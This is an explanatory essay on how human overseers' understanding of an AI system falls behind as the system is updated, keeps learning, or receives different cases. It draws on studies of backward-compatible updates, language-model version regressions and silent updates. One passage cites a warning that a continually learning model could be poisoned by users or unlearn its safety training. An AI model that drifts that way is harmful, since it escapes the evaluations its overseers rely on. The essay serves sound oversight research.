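# Keeping human overseers' understanding current while an AI system keeps changing

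## How a supervisor's understanding of a changing system falls out of date

To judge and correct an AI system's work well, a human overseer needs a fair idea of when the system is right and when it is wrong. People learn this mostly by using the system. For example, a doctor might use a predictor of which patients leaving hospital will be back within a month to help her decide who should enter a costly follow-up programme. Over a year, she learns that she can rely on it for elderly patients. The developer then installs a replacement that is more accurate overall but makes its mistakes on elderly patients, and nobody tells her. She goes on accepting its advice for the patients on whom she should now overrule it.

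A system's *policy* is the rule, usually learned, that it uses to choose what to do in each situation. The predictor's policy turns a patient's record into a recommendation. An *overseer* is a person responsible for judging or correcting a system, like the doctor here. Her *mental model* is what she expects the predictor to do and when she expects it to be wrong. The *error boundary* separates the inputs the predictor handles correctly from those it gets wrong.

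*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) defines the error boundary and the mental model as functions. For a model h and an input x, the error boundary f is true when the output h(x) is correct and false when it is not. The mental model m is true for the inputs on which a person trusts the system. It is based on the features she can see, which may differ from those the system uses. For example, she may know that a patient skips his tablets, while the system has laboratory trends she never looked at. She accepts a mistake when m is true and f is false, and rejects good advice when m is false and f is true. Replacing the model can change f overnight without changing m.

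### Four ways behaviour changes

The doctor's predictor changed because its developer released a new version. This is an *update*, a deliberate replacement or adjustment of a system already in use. Updates are routine in medicine. Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center updates its prostate cancer models every year, according to Ötles, Denton and Wiens (2023). They point out that retraining meant to improve a model can also affect what users expect of it on particular patients.

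An update can change which cases an AI system flags while leaving the total almost the same. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of a commercial mammography system on 117,709 past examinations from Norway's screening programme. The newer version was better overall, giving the top risk score to 689 of the 737 cancers found at screening, against 642 for the older one. There were also 200 interval cancers, which doctors diagnosed only after the screening round had missed them or cleared the woman. The older version gave 90 of these the top score and the newer one 89, but 24 of the original 90, more than a quarter, lost the top score and 23 others gained it. The study was retrospective and no radiologist was relying on either version, so it is evidence that the update changed which cancers got the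 top score, but not that anyone was misled.

*Continual learning* is learning that goes on after deployment, from the system's own use. It can alter a model's weights, the numbers that training sets, and there may be no release date to mark the change. In *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) describe current large language models as largely static, because learning new tasks tends to damage a model's skill at old ones. They warn that a model that did keep learning could come to behave unsafely, either because malicious users fed it poisoned data or because it accidentally unlearned its safety training. This would be *drift*, a change in behaviour, intended or not, that builds up between planned evaluations.

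*Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* (2026), however, argues that agents trained by reward should keep learning once they are in use. They typically stop, even where the reward signal keeps arriving, as it does when a coding assistant records how many of its suggestions programmers accept. If developers take that advice, their overseers will have to keep updating their understanding of a system that changes during use.

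A system's behaviour can also change while its weights stay the same. Many AI products combine a model with written instructions, a memory and a set of tools, and a change to any of these changes what the system does. Such changes can improve the system. Goemans and colleagues cite Big Sleep, a Google DeepMind system that combined a language model with tools such as a code browser and a debugger, and became the first such agent to discover a security flaw unknown to the software's makers. Memory is especially awkward because a system can add to it without any action by the developer. *Learning on the Job* (2026) studies agents that do this, with frozen weights and a store of lessons from past use.

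*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical system that maintains a picture of activity at sea across changes of watch. It passes the relieving officer both observations and its own earlier inferences, and the officer cannot tell them apart. The software is still the version the testers approved, so nothing prompts anyone to test it again. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey of the field, would count much of this as learning. Its criterion for learning in use is persistence, meaning that what the system takes in must accumulate, in the model or in the system around it, and affect later outputs.

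A supervisor's understanding can also go out of date when the system stays the same but the cases it receives change. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) followed a widely used program that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Between three weeks before and three weeks after the hospitals' first COVID-19 cases, the share of patients who triggered an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. Total alerts rose 43%, even though the number of patients fell by a third. Nurses at the University of Michigan reported too many alerts, and the hospital paused them. The study did not measure accuracy, and many of the extra alerts may have been right, because hospitals had cancelled elective surgery and the remaining patients were sicker. But within weeks, a nurse's sense of how often the alarm went off, and for whom, was out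 of date. A milder change occurred in a trial of Google's mammography system at 12 British sites. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that the incoming cases differed enough from earlier ones to require a new threshold.

An overseer who watches the model's version number will catch a new release and may miss everything else.

### Detecting, telling and learning

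*Mental-model lag* is how long an overseer's mental model takes to reflect a change in the system's behaviour. Someone has to detect the change, and someone has to tell the overseer, who then has to learn what the system now gets wrong.

Suppose the hospital switches predictors on day 0, and the doctor discharges one elderly patient a week. Each prediction covers the next 30 days, so it can take a month to find out whether it was right. An analyst notices the excess errors on day 60, a warning about elderly patients reaches the doctor on day 67, and she needs two more weeks to break the old habit, so detection accounts for most of the delay. In a second case, the developer finds the weakness in testing before release, but the warning goes out with the quarterly release notes on day 90. In a third, the doctor hears on day 0 that the predictor is new but not where it fails, so she has to find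 out from her own patients. If five are enough, the fifth goes home on day 35 and the outcome is known by day 65.

| Invented case | Days to detect | Days to be told | Days to learn | Total lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An analyst finds the errors in use | 60 | 7 | 14 | 81 |
| The developer knows at release and warns in quarterly notes | 0 | 90 | 14 | 104 |
| The doctor hears at once of the change, but not of the weakness | 0 | 0 | 65 | 65 |

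Better monitoring would help a great deal in the top row but not in the other two. If the developer replaces the predictor every 60 days and the errors fall somewhere new each time, the doctor never catches up in any row.

Something close to this happened to users of Claude Code, a coding agent, in the spring of 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints to three changes in the product around the model. On March 4 the company lowered the default for how much the agent reasoned before answering. On March 26 it shipped a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour. A bug repeated the clearing on every later turn, so the agent lost track of the reasons for its actions. On April 16 the company added an instruction to keep answers short, which made the agent's code worse.

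The parts of the lag varied in length from case to case. Anthropic announced the March 4 change in a dialog box inside the product, so it told users almost immediately, but most still kept the lower setting. It reversed the change on April 7 after complaints. Anthropic was slower to detect the March 26 bug. It had been looking into complaints since early March but could not at first distinguish them from the normal variation in user feedback, and neither its evaluations nor its staff's own use reproduced the faults. It fixed the bug on April 10 but did not publish its full account until April 23, so users who had spent those weeks learning how the forgetful agent behaved got the explanation 13 days after it stopped applying.

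Learning when an AI is wrong takes time, and Bansal and colleagues used a game to measure how much. Crowd workers judged whether objects on an assembly line were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. Accepting the advice earned 4 cents when Marvin was right and lost 16 when it was wrong, while declining cost nothing, so accepting was worthwhile only if Marvin was right more than 80% of the time. On average, workers got steadily better at knowing when to decline. In one worker's game, Marvin failed on small circles. She learned to overrule it on small red circles, made mistakes on small blue ones, learned those, then slipped again on a red one. She made most of her wrong decisions before about round 45. Marvin's errors depended on two features, and she got feedback after every round, whereas the doctor waits a month for feedback.

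Long experience makes relearning slower still, and rightly so if nothing has changed. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, use a standard formula for how far an ideal learner should move. Someone who starts with a belief p₀ that the AI will be correct, and holds it with the weight of S past cases, should after c successes and f failures believe

(S·p₀ + c) / (S + c + f).

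Suppose the doctor has seen the old predictor handle 200 elderly patients and get 95% of them right, and the new one gets half of such patients right. If she doesn't know about the replacement, she still counts all 200 cases. Her estimate then takes about 100 more elderly patients, or two years at one a week, to fall to 80%, the point at which accepting Marvin's advice no longer helps. If she knows the predictor is new and gives her old experience the weight of only ten cases, it takes about five patients. So a notice that something has changed, even without details, can help a lot, at least for an ideal learner.

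People may not revise their view of an AI even after seeing whether its advice was correct. Biswas and colleagues reanalysed 7,200 trials in which 240 people took or declined an AI's advice, found out whether it had been correct, and then rated its future correctness from 0 to 100. The rating did not change in 67.3% of trials. Some of these people may still have been learning but rounded to the nearest ten or did not bother to report a small shift. Behaviour provides stronger evidence. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants got feedback showing that an assistant was consistently unhelpful. It still persuaded them 61% of the time when they had been unsure of their own answer, which is when people have the most reason to ask for help. The figure fell only among people who were already very confident, to 21%, which was not significantly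 above chance.

### Who is watching, and what they can see

The doctor is a *user or operator*. She sees single outputs in her own setting and sometimes their outcomes, but seldom the instructions behind the system or the results from other hospitals. According to Richard and colleagues, someone in her position needs a usable picture of the system's current state, its likely next actions and its limits, plus the authority and time to step in. That picture is hard to keep current by observation alone. *What Lies Beneath?* (2023) treated it as an open question whether users can even tell that a model has changed when nobody announces it, and ran an experiment to find out. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites earlier work in which users often kept their trust after an update that had made performance worse.

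The EU's AI Act will require developers to supply high-risk systems in a form that lets overseers understand the systems' capacities and limitations, watch for unexpected performance and override the output, as set out in the European Commission's *Article 14*. These duties start on December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and on August 2, 2028 for those built into regulated products, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

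A *developer's reviewer* has the version history, test results and aggregate records, and can run the old system beside the new one, but doesn't see the system as its users do. Some of Anthropic's staff were using a test build of Claude Code instead of the public one, and an unrelated change in how the product displayed reasoning hid the March 26 bug in most command-line sessions. The reviewer often can't see outcomes either. For example, the hospital has the record of whether a patient came back, but the developer doesn't. The AI Act requires developers to collect performance data throughout a high-risk system's life, but the wording in Mishcon's *Article 72*, a law firm's copy of the provision, is that deployers, the organisations that use the system, "may" provide the data, which leaves open where the data come from.

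A *regulator* is furthest from the outputs and relies largely on what developers document and report. Much regulation also depends on evaluating a model before release, which Goemans and colleagues argue becomes less effective as more of a system's ability comes from tools and computing power that others add later. The EU's legislators recognized part of this problem, and the European Commission's *Recital 155* calls monitoring after sale key to addressing the risks of systems that continue to "learn". But a regulator who depends on the developer's monitoring cannot have a more current understanding than the developer, and in the Claude Code case the developer was depending on its users.

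### When an outdated mental model does little harm

An overseer who can easily check each output before acting on it can tolerate being wrong about the system. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) uses the example of a maze. Finding out whether a path runs from entrance to exit may mean searching the whole maze, but if the AI answers yes and highlights a path, a person can trace it and see whether it crosses a wall. The paper is about explanations, not updates, but its reasoning also applies to updates because the person can detect a bad path in the same way whichever version produced it, without knowing which mazes the AI tends to get wrong. The check can confirm that a path exists, but a faulty path does not prove that the maze has no way through.

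Few of the tasks researchers have studied are like this. Fok and Weld reviewed earlier experiments on AI advice with explanations. In all five where the explanation let people verify the answer, person and AI together did better than either alone. Among the much larger number where it did not, including predictions about reoffending, loans and sepsis treatment, only three showed such a gain, and in those the AI's recommendation and confidence score produced it without any explanation. The doctor's case belongs in this larger group, because she can't check the AI's answer at discharge and may not learn the right one until up to a month after she has acted.

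Even when each output is quick to check, a system may produce more than its overseer has time to inspect. She then has to choose which outputs to look at, and she will base that choice on her mental model of the system.

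## An experiment in which a more accurate update made teams perform worse

The example of the doctor and her readmission predictor comes from *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019), which found that a better AI doesn't always make a better team. In the experiment, an update that made an AI more accurate lowered the combined score of the AI and the person using it.

The experiment used the assembly-line game with Marvin described earlier. The right answers were random, so workers could get better at spotting Marvin's mistakes but not at spotting defects. A worker who declined Marvin's advice pressed a "compute" button, which always gave the right answer but earned nothing. Pressing it represented the time an expert spends doing the job herself.

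Marvin began at 80% accuracy. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting right advice and lost 16 cents for accepting wrong advice, so a worker who accepted everything would average 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0 cents a round, the same as one who always pressed the button. To earn anything, a worker had to learn which objects Marvin got wrong.

Each game lasted 150 rounds, and at round 75 the researchers replaced Marvin with a version that was right 85% of the time. The groups differed in where the new version failed. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), a workshop paper by the same authors, gives an example of a compatible update. If the old Marvin failed on blue squares, the new one might fail only on small blue squares. A worker could still safely trust Marvin wherever she had learned to, and at worst she would be too careful with large blue squares. An incompatible update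 might fail on large red circles, where she had been accepting Marvin's answers for 75 rounds. For a third group, the new Marvin was more accurate but still failed on the same kind of object as before.

Compatible updates raised the team's score. Workers who got the incompatible update did worse than they would have with the old, less accurate Marvin, because they had to learn a new error boundary. Their scores dropped after the update and then levelled off again as they learned the new boundary.

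The payoffs explain much of this. A worker who knew exactly when to accept would earn 3.2 cents a round with the old Marvin and 3.4 with the new one. Over the 75 remaining rounds, the update would earn her an extra 15 cents, which a single wrong acceptance would outweigh because it cost 16. The researchers deliberately made mistakes expensive to imitate high-stakes work. If a mistake cost no more than a right answer earned, the same update would do less harm and might help.

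The experiment was also small. Each condition had about 25 paid workers, and the researchers removed the lowest-scoring quarter. That probably excluded people who accepted every recommendation. Those people would have gained about a cent a round from any update to 85% accuracy, wherever the new errors fell. So the finding applies to people who have learned a system well enough to be misled by what they learned. The comparison with no update is weaker than the comparison between the two kinds of update, because no group kept playing with the old Marvin and the researchers extrapolated the no-update line.

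The game also used coloured boxes rather than patients, and it's hard to say whether that makes the update look more or less harmful than it would be in a hospital. The instant feedback should make relearning faster than it would be there, but a doctor has medical knowledge that might help her catch a bad recommendation, and the game was designed so that workers had no comparable knowledge.

### Scoring an update

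In software engineering, an update is backward compatible if programs that relied on the old version still work with the new one. Bansal and colleagues apply the idea to users. For a particular person, an update is compatible if the new version is right on every input where she trusted the old version and it was right. A developer with thousands of users can't track what each of them trusts, so the authors also define a stricter standard that leaves the user out: the new version must be right wherever the old one was. Few updates meet it in full. The *compatibility score* measures how close an update comes. For an old model h₁ and a new model h₂,

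C(h₁, h₂) = (cases both models get right) / (cases h₁ gets right).

Suppose the doctor's predictor handles 1,000 patients and its accuracy rises from 95% to 98%. The old version got 950 patients right, and the new one gets 20 wrong. If the old version was right about all 20, both versions are right about 930 patients, and the score is 930/950, or about 0.98.

But if all 20 errors are among 200 elderly patients whom the old version handled perfectly, accuracy for elderly patients has dropped to 90%, while for everyone else it has risen from about 94% to 100%. The doctor has learned to rely on the predictor for elderly patients and to be careful with the rest, but it is now more accurate for the rest. With Marvin's payoffs, she would still do better to accept its advice on elderly patients than to refuse all of it, but accepting it would earn her half as much per patient on average as before.

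The example contradicts the paper's remark that the score will be 0 if all the errors are new. All 20 errors are new, and the score is 0.98. The paper's formula gives 0 only if the new version fails on every case the old one got right, which a version with 98% accuracy cannot do.

The remark would be true of a second measure, which three of the same authors helped introduce a year later. In *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems*, Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues (2020) calculate the share of the new version's errors that the old version also made. They advise developers to report both measures, because a very accurate new model can have a high compatibility score even when most of its errors are new.

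| The new version's 20 errors | Compatibility score | Share of errors that are old |
|---|---|---|
| All on patients the old version also got wrong | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Ten on those patients, ten on patients it got right | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| All on patients the old version got right | 0.98 | 0.00 |

Neither measure shows whether the new errors fall on one kind of patient. The bottom row is the same whether the 20 patients are all elderly or a random mixture. To find the problem, the developer would first have to know that the doctor goes by age, and then compute the score for elderly patients alone, where it is 0.90.

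### Training the new version to keep old successes

Bansal and colleagues also measured how compatible ordinary retraining is. They trained one model on 200 examples and a second on 5,000, and averaged the results over 500 runs. The prediction tasks were whether a convicted person would reoffend, whether a borrower would fail to repay and whether a patient would die in hospital. They used both logistic regression, a simple method that adds up weighted features, and a small neural network. The figures below are the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case, such as a patient who died, above a randomly chosen negative one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

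| Data and method | First model | Second model | Compatibility score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending, logistic regression | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Credit, logistic regression | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Hospital deaths, logistic regression | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| Reoffending, neural network | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Credit, neural network | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Hospital deaths, neural network | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.76 |

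With logistic regression on the hospital data, the second model ranked patients better but was wrong about 60% of the patients the first had got right. Accuracy can rise despite that many new errors only if the first model was poor. If the first is right on a share a of patients, the second can be right on at most 1 − 0.6a, which exceeds a only when a is below 62.5%. Few products go from 200 training examples to 5,000 in one update, so a typical developer would probably see the new model keep more of the old one's correct answers.

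Retraining a model can introduce new errors even when the data stay the same. Srivastava and colleagues trained pairs of logistic regression models on identical credit records, changing only the random seed. The models averaged 70.5% accuracy, and the second model in each pair misclassified an average of 5.5% of the cases the first had classified correctly.

Ordinary training takes no account of the old model, so Bansal and colleagues added a term that does. If L is the usual loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce, their version is

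L_c = L + λ·D,

where D equals L on examples the old model got right and 0 on the others. In effect, an example the old model got right counts 1 + λ times and any other example counts once. With λ = 1, breaking a right answer costs twice as much as failing to repair a wrong one.

Raising λ made the new models more compatible with the old ones, at first with little loss of performance and then with more. The researchers also tried penalties that pushed the new model to imitate the old one's probabilities, either on every case or only on those the old model had got right. These penalties did worse on all three sets of records because the old model was less accurate and its confidence was unreliable.

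A developer could instead retrain the users. Bansal and colleagues doubt that this is always practical. Updates may come often, and experts have little time for repeated training. A single update can move the error boundary in many places, all of which users would have to relearn. Someone also has to prepare the lessons, or at least a summary of what changed, and the authors think it is often impossible to put such a summary in terms people can understand. (Researchers have since tested ways of showing users what an update changed.)

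In Microsoft's blog post *Creating better AI partners* (2019), members of the team also recommend explaining the change when compatibility would reduce accuracy too much.

### Language-model updates that break right answers

Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024), in *MUSCLE*, applied the argument about users' mental models to language models. They point out that replacing one wrong answer with another can also cause trouble, because the user may have learned to cope with the old mistake. Their remedy again uses the old model in training. They fine-tune a small add-on to the new model, pulling it towards the new model's predictions where it predicts the next piece of text correctly and towards the old model's where it doesn't. This cut the number of newly broken answers by up to 40%, for example in the update from Llama 1 to Llama 2, two generations of Meta's open model.

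Some later methods limit such losses instead of penalizing them. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) does this for a model that answers questions about images and is being given the option to decline. It sets the threshold for declining by checking, on images held back from training, how many previously correct answers the model would lose.

Several studies from 2026 measure how often an updated model gets questions wrong that the previous version got right, the same kind of error that the update introduced in Bansal's experiment. They compare models on test questions without observing users, so they don't measure how often these errors mislead people.

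A language model can answer the same question differently on two tries, so when a new version gets a question wrong that the old one got right, the change may be due to chance. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) therefore asked three OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the same 900 questions 50 times each. They counted a newer model as reliably worse on a question if its share of right answers was at least 20 percentage points lower and the difference was statistically significant. Accuracy on hard mathematics problems rose from 45.7% with GPT-5.4 to 53.0% with GPT-5.5, but while GPT-5.5 was reliably better on 17% of the problems, it was reliably worse on 6%.

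Xu and Wu made nine such comparisons, covering three sets of questions and three upgrades, including the direct one from GPT-5.4 to Sol. Average accuracy rose in six comparisons, but in each of those the newer model did reliably worse on between 4.4% and 8.3% of questions. They chose question sets on which the models were neither nearly always right nor nearly always wrong, so the rates in everyday use may well be lower.

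Their data also show that a user can learn little by trying a few favourite questions on the new version. With one randomly chosen answer per version, 175 answers went from right to wrong across the nine comparisons, but only 87 of those were among the 202 reliable losses. Trying each question once would therefore have missed more than half of the reliable losses, and about half of the losses it did find would have been on questions that had not reliably got worse.

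Losses can also be concentrated in one subject, as in the doctor's case. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked smaller open models 2,000 questions ten times each. From Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, accuracy rose 1.6 points overall, with 11.0% of questions becoming reliably better and 10.3% reliably worse. The new version improved in economics, law and psychology but got worse in physics, so a physics student who had learned when to trust Llama 3 would have been worse off with its more accurate successor. From Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, two versions of Alibaba's open model, law was the subject that got worse, although chance could explain the total number of losses in that pair.

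Some compatibility scores for language models are nearly as low as the one for hospital deaths. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) reports the share of the old model's right answers that the new one gets wrong, which is 1 minus the compatibility score. Across five updates of small open models, this share ranged from 2.6% (Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, on school mathematics) to 55.2% (an update of Mistral's model, on a harder set). The Mistral update raised accuracy by 1.8 points, but its compatibility score was about 0.45. Sheng and Lu took one answer to each question from each version, so some of these losses may not be reliable.

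They also looked for a signal that could warn of a broken answer as it appeared. On one large set of multiple-choice questions, the new model's low confidence was a good warning if the old model was known to have been right. Users seldom know that, and without it the signal scored only 0.59 to 0.63, where 0.5 is chance. Sheng and Lu then tried sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model. This raised accuracy by 1.8 points in one test, made no difference in a second and lowered it by 0.3 in a third, even though they had picked the warning signals with hindsight.

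The same update can be good for one user and bad for another, depending on how they instruct the model. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, studied language models that grade search results from 0 to 3 for relevance, and compared the grades with people's. They changed the model while keeping the instructions fixed. With a single prompt that asked for a grade, replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini reduced exact agreement with the human grades from 56% to 36% on one collection and from 60% to 39% on another. The same replacement raised agreement on both collections when the model worked through a list of questions about each passage.

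Yu and colleagues report that, with the single prompt, the update lost 28% of the older model's correct grades. Their agreement figures imply a larger loss. Agreement fell about 21 points from a little under 60%, which is already more than a third of the correct grades. The 28% must therefore be a share of all grades, which makes it nearly half of the correct ones. Smaller updates did less damage. From Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash, two Google models released within a few months of each other, the loss was 2.3% of all grades.

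Some failures affect only the format of the output. On Xu and Wu's test of following instructions, accuracy fell by 3.9 points from GPT-5.5 to Sol under strict marking, but by 0.04 when the marking overlooked small layout errors. A person reading the answers might not notice such errors, but a program that expects an exact layout could fail. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes similar faults in a small manual test of Anthropic's Claude models. One version wrapped its output in extra data, and another wrote JavaScript when the task called for Python. A database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. The study suggests that a silent change in the infrastructure was the cause, but ordinary variation between answers could produce the same result.

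Companies that build on these models have to relearn them as well, mostly by rewriting their prompts. *Prompt Migration* (2025) gives a rare figure for how long that takes. At the software company Tursio, the first move to a new model took a couple of months. A set of tests that showed which tasks had failed and a guide to prompting the new model cut this to a couple of weeks. According to Yu and colleagues, Google released four versions of Gemini Flash in three and a half months of 2026, about one every five weeks. At that pace, a team that needed two months for each move would still be working on the first when the next version came out.

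## An experiment on whether people notice unannounced updates

When a team moves its product to a new language model, the people using the product may not know. *Silent Updates* (2026) uses the term *silent update* for a change that materially affects what users see but has no matching public disclosure. Altering a safety filter or switching models partway through a session can count. *You've Changed* (2025) shows that software can detect some changes from samples of a model's text, but most users have only their own impressions to go on.

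Vikram Mohanty, Jude Lim and Kurt Luther tested how good those impressions are in *What Lies Beneath?*, presented in full in 2025. They borrowed a task from Civil War Photo Sleuth, a website where volunteers try to identify people in American Civil War photographs. A user submits a portrait, a face-recognition model returns a ranked list of similar faces, and the user decides which, if any, show the same person. The researchers built a copy of the search page and recruited 252 people online. Each person made eight searches with seven portraits, so one portrait came up twice. In each search, they compared at least three results with the portrait and then rated the model's accuracy from −100 to 100. From the second search on, they also judged whether the model was the same as in the previous search.

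For each search, the page randomly used either a 2017 or a 2021 Microsoft model. The 2021 model was much better on the study's 20 portraits.

| Average over the 20 portraits | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Average precision (higher when correct matches rank nearer the top) | 0.41 | 0.79 |
| Share of correct matches found | 0.54 | 0.76 |
| Number of results returned | 378 | 20 |

People judged correctly whether the model had changed 48.87% of the time. They were right in 56.98% of cases when it had changed and in 38.38% when it had not. They tended to answer "different" in both cases, and did so slightly more often when nothing had changed (61.62%), so the 56.98% does not show that they could spot changes. Someone who always answered "different" would have been right about 56% of the time.

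When people compared two searches, the page showed how many results each had returned and how long each had taken, which were clues to whether the model had changed. By the paper's counts for the 20 portraits, a person who attributed every list of more than 35 faces to one model and every shorter list to the other would have been right about three-quarters of the time. But nobody could have known that cut-off in advance, and the number of results also depended heavily on the portrait. The older model returned more than 600 faces for nine portraits and fewer than 65 for eight others, so a long list followed by a short one didn't necessarily mean the model had changed.

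In the researchers' analysis, neither the number of results nor the response time predicted people's answers. The difference in how accurate the two searches had seemed did. (The results section reports that a larger difference made people more likely to call the models different. The methods section reads the same coefficient the other way, which makes less sense.)

How accurate a single search seems is a poor guide to which model was used. People rated the newer model's accuracy at 33.6 on average and the older one's at 18.3, so on average they did sense the improvement. But the published statistics imply a standard deviation of about 56 points, so a random search on the newer model would get a higher rating than a random search on the older one only about 58% of the time. The researchers could see the difference because they had 2,016 searches to average, while each participant had only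 eight.

People also behaved differently with the newer model without knowing they had it. They spent about 17 seconds less on each search and scrolled through about 12 fewer results, and the odds that they would declare a given pair of faces a match were 46% higher. Believing the model had changed had almost no effect on their behavior.

Failing to notice the update seems to have done people little harm. They found 62.6% of the correct matches in the newer model's lists and 56.1% of those in the older model's, and about four in five of the matches they declared were right with either. The paper calls this a minimal improvement, but its measure counts only matches that the model had listed. It therefore gives the newer model no credit for listing a correct match for 16 of the 20 portraits, compared with 12 for the older one. Counting those extra four, people found roughly 50% more correct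 matches with the newer model. They could benefit from the update without noticing it because it gave them better candidates to judge. In the game with Marvin, by contrast, an update could mean that a habit people had learned now led to an expensive mistake.

The experiment asked about changes after every search, which made them easier to notice than usual. But changes were also harder to notice because the participants were new to the task, almost every search used a different portrait, and the model could switch back and forth. A real update usually happens once and stays in place, so a regular user can gather evidence for weeks. The participants got no better at spotting changes as the experiment went on, but they each made only seven comparisons.

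### Ten users who knew there was a new model

In April 2023, Civil War Photo Sleuth added the newer model beside the older one, with a button for switching between them. Mohanty and colleagues asked ten active users to each investigate ten photographs with both models over two weeks and keep a diary. The users knew which model was new, but nobody told them how it differed.

Seven of the ten users generally favoured the newer model. For individual photographs, the ten chose the newer model 54 times, the older model 27 times and both together 19 times. Much of the disagreement was about the length of the lists. One user gave up looking after the first 50 faces, while another enjoyed the possibility that the right man was far down the page.

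The users also developed conflicting theories about how the models worked. Some thought the newer model was better at matching eyes and ears, while one thought it checked hairstyle first. Two suspected that the older model took soldiers' caps into account. One concluded that the newer model, which was built to compare faces, was also reading words on the photographs. Two users found the older model slower, and one of them attributed this to its longer lists, although both models took the same time to return results.

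The researchers didn't test most of these theories, so some may be right. They also didn't measure whether wrong theories led to wrong identifications, and ten volunteers are too few to show how common such beliefs are. But the volunteers were experienced users comparing two clearly labelled models, and they still couldn't agree on what had changed.

### Why beliefs move slowly

If a user sees whether each output was right and counts every trial equally, the ideal learner's formula given earlier reduces to successes divided by trials so far. This Bayesian average works well as long as the system's reliability stays the same.

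Suppose an overseer has watched a system for 100 trials and it was right in 90. Its reliability then drops to 60%, and nobody tells her. After n more trials she will have seen, on average, 90 + 0.6n successes in 100 + n trials. Her estimate falls halfway, to 75%, when

(90 + 0.6n) / (100 + n) = 0.75,

which gives n = 100. So it takes as many new trials as she had old ones, and an overseer with 1,000 trials behind her would need another 1,000.

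She can learn faster by giving earlier trials less weight. If she reduces the weight of every earlier trial by 5% each time a new one comes in, the gap between her estimate and the truth also shrinks by about 5% per trial. The gap halves in about 14 trials, since 0.95^14 is about 0.49.

| Trials since the drop | Estimate, all trials equal | Estimate, 5% discount |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 14 | 86% | 75% |
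| 50 | 80% | 62% |
| 100 | 75% | 60% |
| 500 | 65% | 60% |

With Marvin's payoffs and their 80% threshold, an overseer who weighed all trials equally would keep accepting the system's advice for about 50 trials after the drop, losing an average of 4 cents on each. If she applied the discount, she would stop after about eight.

The discount also makes her estimate noisier. However many trials she watches, her estimate is never more precise than one based on about 39 equally weighted trials. If the system stays at 90%, she will typically be off by about 5 points, whereas an overseer who weighted all trials equally would be off by about 3 points after 100 trials and 1 point after 1,000. Occasionally, a chance run of failures will convince the first overseer that a system that hasn't changed has got worse. The best discount depends on how often the system changes, which she doesn't know if its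 updates are unannounced.

In experiments, people lag behind changes but also give recent results extra weight. Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, reanalysed data from 240 students who classified ships with the help of automated advice. After each ship, the students found out whether the advice had been right and estimated the chance that it would be right next time. The reliability of the advice changed without warning. In one version, it fell from 90% to 30% for 40 ships and then returned to 90%. On average, the students' estimates followed these changes late and only partway.

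A discounted average can explain why the most recent result had a large effect on the students' estimates, but an equal-weight average can't. In one version, which psychologists call the delta rule, a person moves her estimate a fixed fraction of the way towards each new result. A fraction of 5% reproduces the overseer's discount. Strickland and colleagues also describe a variant with a slow estimate and a fast one, in which the person normally uses the slow one but switches to the fast one when results surprise her enough. In principle, this would let an overseer keep a steady estimate while nothing changes and still react quickly to an update.

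Trust can also drop quickly and then fail to recover. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) describes a game in which people saw an AI's answer and its stated confidence, then bet up to 10 cents on whether the answer was right. After ten ordinary rounds, one group saw five wrong answers in a row, all with high confidence. The AI then behaved normally for the remaining 45 rounds, but this group bet about 5 cents a round, compared with about 7 in a group that never saw those errors, and its bets were no higher in the last 20 rounds. When the errors affected only mathematics questions or only trivia, people bet less on the other kind too. Users may therefore keep avoiding a system after its developer repairs a fault, even for work that the fault never affected.

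### An unchanged answer may hide a changed belief

All these studies either ask people what they believe or infer it from what they do, and the two methods can give different answers. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reports the 7,200 trials mentioned earlier, in which most people's ratings of an AI did not change. The 240 participants used one simulated assistant for ten questions in each of three kinds of task. The assistant was right on 30% of the grammar questions, 60% of the travel plans and 90% of the questions about pictures.

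The assistant's reliability shifted sharply whenever the task changed, but people carried their beliefs about its reliability from one task to the next. A final rating 10 points higher in one task went with a starting rating 3 to 4 points higher in the next. Within a task, people revised their ratings in the right direction, but only about half as far as an ideal learner would have. The ratings were the main predictor of whether people let the assistant answer for them.

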